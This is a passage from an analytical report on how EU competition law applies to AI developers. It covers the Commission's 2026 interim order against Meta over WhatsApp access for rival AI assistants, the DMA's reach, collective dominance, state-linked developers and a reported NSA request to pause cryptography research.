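| 4 December 2025 | The Commission opens an investigation |
| 9 February 2026 | The Commission tells Meta that it intends to impose interim measures |
| 4 March 2026 | Meta replaces the ban with a fee for each message |
| 15 April 2026 | The Commission objects to the fee as well |
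| 9 June 2026 | The Commission orders Meta to restore free access within five working days |
| August 2026 | Meta appeals to the General Court |
| 20 October 2026 | The Commission publishes the full decision |

The order came just under eight months after Meta changed its policy and nearly five months after the ban took effect for existing assistants. It lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first.

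To order interim measures, the Commission must show that the company has "at first sight" broken competition law, and that action is urgently needed to prevent serious and irreparable harm to competition. According to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), WhatsApp has apparently been dominant among consumer messaging apps in Europe since at least January 2023. The Commission found the matter urgent because small companies can still challenge large ones in the market for AI assistants.

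The Commission's published reasoning is bolder than this suggests. Schrepel (2026), in *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)*, explains that the Commission relied on a 2025 judgment about Google's Android Auto and did not require access to be indispensable to rival assistants. Meta had built the interface for others to use, so it is in the same position as Nimbus with chips it bought to rent out. Earlier cases in which a dominant firm cut off an existing customer were decided under the stricter indispensability test. Of the 676 Commission decisions Schrepel analysed, this is the only one that cites the Android Auto judgment.

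Meta argued that assistants did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified the ban, and that the fee had restored real access. The Commission rejected all three arguments, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The size of the fee supports the Commission on the third. Meta charged between €0.049 and €0.1323 per message, depending on the country. An assistant that sent a user ten replies a day would owe Meta roughly €15 to €40 a month for that user, which a free service could not afford.

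Meta also objects that the Commission is letting OpenAI and other huge companies use a paid product for free. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports that Meta called this "regulatory overreach" at the expense of the European businesses that pay. The complaint has some merit, since a lawful price need not be zero, and Schrepel finds no earlier Commission order under Article 102 that set one. But Meta had charged nothing for these replies before October 2025. The decision leaves open what fee Meta could lawfully charge, so a win for the Commission in the main case would not settle that question.

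The appeal does not automatically suspend the order. Lawyers at Steptoe, whose analysis PYMNTS summarised, expect the final outcome of the main case to depend on whether WhatsApp is indispensable to AI assistants, though the Commission maintains that this is the wrong test. If the courts accept the Commission's view, companies will have a reason to be wary of opening their systems, because closing them again could be illegal.

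Such orders are very rare. The previous one, against the chipmaker Broadcom, was in 2019, according to Ribera (2026), *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, and Houthoff's *A rare show of force* (2026). The Commission's own press release dates it to 2009, apparently by mistake, which is probably why some newspapers called the new order the first in 17 years. The order before Broadcom's was in 2001, against the data company IMS Health, and EU judges suspended it within months.

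Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, promised to use the power again in similar circumstances. Italy's competition authority acted even faster, imposing its own interim measures on Meta in December 2025. In the Nimbus illustration, stopping the abuse after eight months would cut the gain from €12 billion to about €1.3 billion, well below the maximum fine. The Meta case is good evidence against the idea that competition law is always enforced too late. But the circumstances were unusually favourable, because Meta announced its policy in public, the excluded companies complained, and the Commission could tell Meta to go back to what it had been doing. None of that would be true of a secret cartel, or of a company that had never given its rivals access.

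### Acting in advance

The DMA is supposed to avoid the wait by imposing duties before any abuse occurs. WhatsApp is already a designated service, but the Commission did not use the DMA against Meta, probably because of how the DMA's duties are worded. The duty to give businesses access on fair terms applies to app stores, search engines and social networks, but not to messaging. A separate duty requires large messaging services to work with rival messaging services, and ChatGPT is not really a messaging service.

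The DMA covers some AI products more clearly than others. The regulation lists ten kinds of service, including search engines, operating systems, cloud computing and "virtual assistants". It defines an assistant as software that responds to requests by giving access to other services or controlling devices. A chatbot that books flights fits this description better than one that only answers questions. AI models are not on the list, so a company that sells access to a model is outside the DMA unless the model is part of a listed service. To add a new kind of service, the European Parliament and the member states would have to amend the regulation.

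Speed is also a difficulty under the DMA. The DMA presumes that a company is a gatekeeper only if its service has had enough users in each of the last three financial years, so a developer that overtook its rivals within a year would not meet this condition. The Commission can still designate such a company after a market investigation. If the company's position is not yet entrenched but foreseeably will be, the Commission can impose only some of the duties. The investigation should take about a year, and the company then has six months to comply. For a newcomer, the DMA could therefore be slower than the interim measures against Meta. It works fastest against companies that the Commission has already designated, as in the orders on Google's search data and Android.

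Tech Policy Press' *WhatsApp as a stress test for interim measures* describes the work of Carla Farinhas, who favours using competition law alongside the DMA. Farinhas argues that harmful practices can become so entrenched during long investigations that a final decision cannot undo them. Lianos likewise argues for precautionary intervention, which means acting before the harm is certain. One objection is that an authority acting early will sometimes be wrong and may stop a company from doing something useful.

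The case for acting early is stronger when the authority's order is temporary and easy to reverse. If Meta wins its case, it can start charging again and will have lost some fees, but a start-up that closed while waiting for a decision will not reopen. The case for an early break-up is much weaker, because a break-up would be about as hard to undo as the harm it was meant to prevent.

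## The number of AI developers and their ties to states

In the WhatsApp case, the Commission faced a single private company with a dominant product and a large European business to protect. Those conditions change with Hua and Belfield's last two variables, which are the number of organisations that lead in AI and whether they are private companies or states.

### One leader or many

The Verfassungsblog essay describes three cases: a single developer is clearly ahead, three to five share the lead, or tens or even hundreds have systems of similar capability. Hua and Belfield argue that enforcement may be stronger against a single leader than in a crowded market, because regulators could more easily prove its market power and might review its acquisitions more strictly. They also warn that control of technology, wealth and power could become concentrated, which might weaken enforcement. They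 draw no conclusion about three to five developers, although that case is the closest to the present.

The argument about a single leader has some merit, because EU law gives a dominant company a "special responsibility" not to harm competition. Conduct that is lawful for a small company can therefore be illegal for a large one. A cloud company with 5% of the market can usually ask its customers to buy only from it. If Nimbus, the invented chip-renting company, did the same with 60%, it might be committing an abuse. Under *Towercast*, authorities can also challenge a dominant company's small acquisitions.

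But the Commission has to prove abuse as well as dominance. In *Intel Corporation Inc v European Commission* (2017), the Court of Justice held that Article 102 is not meant to stop a company from winning a dominant position on its merits, or to keep less efficient rivals in business. A developer that captured 90% of the market simply by building better AI would not have broken any rule. The Commission can challenge unfairly high prices, but it rarely does, because it has to show that a price is both excessive and unfair. That would be very hard to prove for a model that cost billions to develop and almost nothing to copy.

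This undermines the essay's conclusion, because effective enforceability depends on achieving the law's objectives, and a lawful monopoly may not lower prices or make power less concentrated. If there were a hundred developers, the Commission might never prove that any of them was dominant, but probably none would be, and customers would have plenty of choice. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that, when a company abuses its position, the Commission is more likely to win the case if the company is obviously dominant.

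The essay's count of developers also fits competition law poorly, because it ranks them by capability rather than market power. A company with a mediocre model could be dominant because it controls the phones people use the model on. A company that kept the world's best model for its own research would have no share of the market for AI models, because it wouldn't sell the model.

### A few rivals

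In late 2026 the strongest models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. CERRE, a Brussels think tank, writes in *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) that the most advanced models appear concentrated in a few mostly American firms, while the rest of the industry is more fragmented. The number of leading developers is therefore at the low end of the essay's middle case. CERRE thinks private power could spread more widely if AI becomes a commodity, but does not treat this as guaranteed.

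Like the pricing agents, a few firms can keep prices high without making an agreement that Article 101 would prohibit. If each expects the others to match a price cut, none gains by making one. Article 102 could still apply, because it bans abuse of a dominant position by "one or more" undertakings. Several companies can hold a dominant position together if they behave in the market as a single entity, and the Court of Justice held in *Compagnie Maritime Belge* (2000) that this does not require an agreement between them.

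Collective dominance is hard to prove, as the Commission learned when it blocked a merger between two British package-holiday companies in 1999. The deal would have left three large tour operators, and the Commission expected them to stop competing hard. In *Airtours* (2002), the General Court annulled the decision and set out three conditions:

- Each company can see whether the others are keeping to the common policy.
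- The others can retaliate, so a company that breaks ranks does not gain.
- Customers and outside competitors cannot undermine the arrangement.

The leading AI developers do not currently seem to meet these conditions. They publish list prices, but large customers can negotiate, and a new model can quickly change what a given price buys. Chinese developers offer models that customers can download and run themselves, which limits how far the leaders could raise prices together. Even if the Commission proved collective dominance, it would still have to prove abuse, and charging the same high price as competitors is hard to classify as abuse.

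Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that these leading developers share information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to detect Chinese competitors that use the outputs of American models to gain an edge. A warning about suspicious accounts need not reveal anything about prices or future products, so sharing one looks fairly safe under Article 101. A joint decision about which customers to turn away would be riskier. With so few leaders, each could learn most of what it wanted to know from even a small amount of information about release dates.

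### States that trade

EU competition law applies to a state-linked developer according to what it does, whoever owns it. A government laboratory is an undertaking when it sells access to its model, but not when it builds a model only for the country's army. Nor is it an undertaking when it buys supplies for that military work, because in *FENIN* (2006) the Court of Justice ruled that Spanish public bodies were not acting as undertakings when they bought medical supplies for free public healthcare. A government could therefore buy up a large share of the world's AI chips for a military project, leaving none for a developer like Lark, and Article 102 would not apply.

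The 2023 paper cites a case about states that did trade. From 1963 to 1976, state trading organisations in the Soviet Union, Poland, Hungary, Czechoslovakia and East Germany sold aluminium to a group of western producers, mainly through the trading firm Brandeis Goldschmidt. In return they promised, with a few exceptions, not to sell aluminium to anyone else in the West, because the western producers wanted to protect their prices. The European Commission held in *Aluminium imports from eastern Europe* (1985), adopted in December 1984, that the trading organisations were undertakings, whatever their status at home. Sovereign immunity would not have protected them even if they had been legally indistinguishable from the state, because it covers acts of government and not trade.

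In the same case, East Germany banned exports of primary aluminium in 1973, and its trading organisation withdrew from the arrangement. A western manufacturer could not get East German metal before or after the ban, but competition law applied only to the earlier restriction. Similarly, the Commission could challenge a state-owned AI company's refusal to supply a European rival, but not that state's ban on exporting the model.

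The 1984 decision is a better precedent on jurisdiction than an example of effective enforcement, because the arrangement had ended eight years earlier.

### Conduct outside Europe

The leading judgment on conduct abroad is again *Intel*. Inside Global Tech's *The European Court of Justice's judgment in Intel* (2017) explains that Intel had given rebates to Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker, on processors made and sold outside Europe for computers built in China. Intel argued that the Commission had no jurisdiction over them. The Court of Justice disagreed, because the rebates were part of a strategy to keep Lenovo laptops with a rival's processors off the market everywhere, including in Europe.

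According to Competition Bulletin (2017), this was the first time the Court itself had accepted effects in Europe as a basis for jurisdiction. According to Bird & Bird's *CJEU mandates effects based assessment of loyalty rebates under Article 102 TFEU*, probable effects are enough, and the Commission can judge a company's strategy as a whole instead of examining each deal separately. A foreign developer that locked up the supply of chips could therefore break EU law without selling anything in Europe.

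Jurisdiction was not enough to uphold Intel's fine, because the Court also sent the dispute over the rebates back to the General Court, where the Commission lost. A fine is also hard to collect from a company with no assets in Europe. Hua and Belfield conclude, probably rightly, that competition law is harder to apply to an actor that is a state or behaves like one. But they attribute this to jurisdiction, where the law is fairly robust as long as the actor is trading, and the remedy looks weaker.

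### Encouragement and compulsion

A private company may argue that a state made it restrict competition. In *Ladbroke Racing* (1997), the Court of Justice held that Articles 101 and 102 apply only to what companies do on their own initiative. The articles do not apply if national law requires the conduct or leaves no room for competition. The courts developed this rule mainly for the laws of EU countries, and it is less clear how far an order from a government outside the EU would excuse a company.

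A government's encouragement does not excuse companies from competition law. Two of the western aluminium producers, Alcan and BACO, argued that the British government had supported the arrangement. The European Commission accepted that the government had supported it from 1965, when Britain was still outside the European Community, but found that it had never forced the companies to take part. Alcan's former managing director thought that the government might even have suggested the idea, but a colleague had written in a handwritten note in 1965, "We have been talked into it from the start by Germans and Swiss." The Commission added that the companies' position would have been the same even if the British government had intended them to break Community law.

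In *Asia Motor France* (1996), the General Court accepted that a company might have a defence even without a binding law if the authorities had put it under irresistible pressure, for instance by threatening measures that would cause it heavy losses. The company needs solid evidence of that pressure.

### The cryptography statement

An event in December 2026 illustrates how difficult these distinctions could be to draw with AI. This report does not allege that any company broke competition law.

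In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic 2026). They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and were not publishing their methods. Both were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

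They did not mention a pause in research. But *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, cites unnamed sources who said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused such work at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US code-breaking agency. VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) also reports the request but says it was unclear whether every company had complied.

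The companies are undertakings, and the safeguards affect European customers, though perhaps not substantially. Article 101 specifically mentions agreements that limit technical development. The main question would be whether the companies decided on the restrictions together. If each answered the NSA separately, there was no agreement between them, and a joint announcement would not change that. If they agreed among themselves which research to stop, or used the agency to learn each other's plans, a competition authority might see this as coordination.

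The companies could then seek an exemption under Article 101(3). Keeping attack methods secret would be easier to defend because it plainly benefits anyone who uses the internet. A joint pause in research would be harder, partly because the companies endorsed the view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. They would also have to explain why each company could not have acted alone.

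A defence of compulsion looks weak if the NSA only made a request, because the British government's support did not excuse the aluminium producers. But requests from a security agency can be hard to refuse. According to VandeHei, the NSA sometimes slows the release of new models, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several, so a developer might say that it feared for its next product. The public statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the government was right to make such decisions would not help that argument.

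The NSA is considering stricter rules, including US security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptographic work. The Jerusalem Post reports that it is unclear whether these would be formal requirements. If they were, the companies would have a much better defence. The rules could also shut out competitors, since a small European developer would struggle to get US clearances for its staff. The EU could not use competition law to challenge a US government decision.

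### Pressure from Washington

Governments can also pressure the enforcer. Lancieri (2025) argues in *AI regulation* that governments use regulation to promote their national interests in AI, while companies try to benefit from the resulting rivalry. The United States has openly defended its technology companies against the EU.

In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum that threatened tariffs in response to foreign fines and rules aimed at American technology companies. In September 2025 the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion for favouring its own advertising technology. The decision came several days late, reportedly because the EU's trade commissioner had objected. Trump threatened a trade investigation the same day. That December the US Trade Representative warned that European service companies could face fees or restrictions if the EU did not change course, and listed the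 French AI developer Mistral as an example.

These threats bear on the Commission's independence, which is part of Hua and Belfield's detection test. They do not affect its jurisdiction. So far the pressure has not stopped enforcement. The Commission fined Google, and in 2026 it issued its orders on WhatsApp, Google's search data and Android. But outsiders cannot see which cases it decided not to open.

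Hua and Belfield noted in 2021 that the Commission's investigations of Google had led to similar ones in Russia, Brazil, Turkey and South Korea. This influence outside Europe gives the American government a further reason to object to EU cases. It also makes the essay's distinction between private and state-linked developers less clear, because a powerful state can protect a wholly private company.

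### Two combined scenarios

Changing several variables at once gives different results from changing them one at a time. For example, in one scenario, AI advances gradually, compute is scarce, and five private companies share the lead. In another, a single developer backed by a foreign government pulls far ahead within a year and sells its system across Europe.

| Test | Gradual progress, scarce compute, five private firms | Rapid progress, one state-backed developer |
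|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | Clear | Clear for sales in Europe, but not for acts of government |
| Absence of loopholes | Firms may stop competing without an agreement | Dominance may be lawful, and the state may compel the conduct |
| Detection | Compute is measurable, but collective dominance is hard to prove | Dominance is obvious, but the evidence is abroad |
| Remedy or sanction | There is time for a remedy if the Commission can prove a breach | The state can pay the fines and retaliate |

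Each variable in the first scenario, taken separately, seems to help regulators. They have time, they can count the chips, and all five companies are private. But scarce compute also keeps newcomers out, and slow progress makes the five companies' products more alike and their behaviour easier to predict, which brings them closer to meeting the *Airtours* conditions. Rivals can count chips too. If Nimbus ordered enough hardware to start a price war, the other four might notice and prepare to respond, so Nimbus might not try. All five could keep prices high for years without communicating, and the Commission would probably have no case despite its excellent data. It would do better to block any merger that reduced the five to four, and to help a sixth company enter.

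In the second scenario, the Commission has a partial answer to each problem taken separately. Interim measures help with speed, state immunity does not cover trade, and the developer would clearly be dominant. These answers are much less useful when the problems occur together. An interim order works on a company that fears daily penalties, but a government could pay them for the developer. It could also forbid the developer to hand over documents. If the Commission ordered the developer to supply a European rival, the government could ban exports of the system, and the refusal to supply would then be an act of state rather than a commercial decision.

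By then many European businesses might depend on the system, so the Commission would have to weigh a competition case against the risk of losing access altogether. If the developer had state backing, even timely enforcement might not be enough. Experts surveyed on European AI governance for *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) strongly supported antitrust measures against concentrated power in AI, but expected governments to struggle to keep pace.

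The variables also influence each other, as Lianos argues the features of new technologies generally do. Rapid progress makes it more likely that one developer will pull ahead, and a government has more reason to take control of a developer that does. A company could be private when the Commission opened an investigation and effectively part of the state by the time the Commission reached a decision. Even if each of the essay's six variables had only two settings, there would be 64 combinations. A regulator could not study them all, but could start with those in which one change makes the next more likely.
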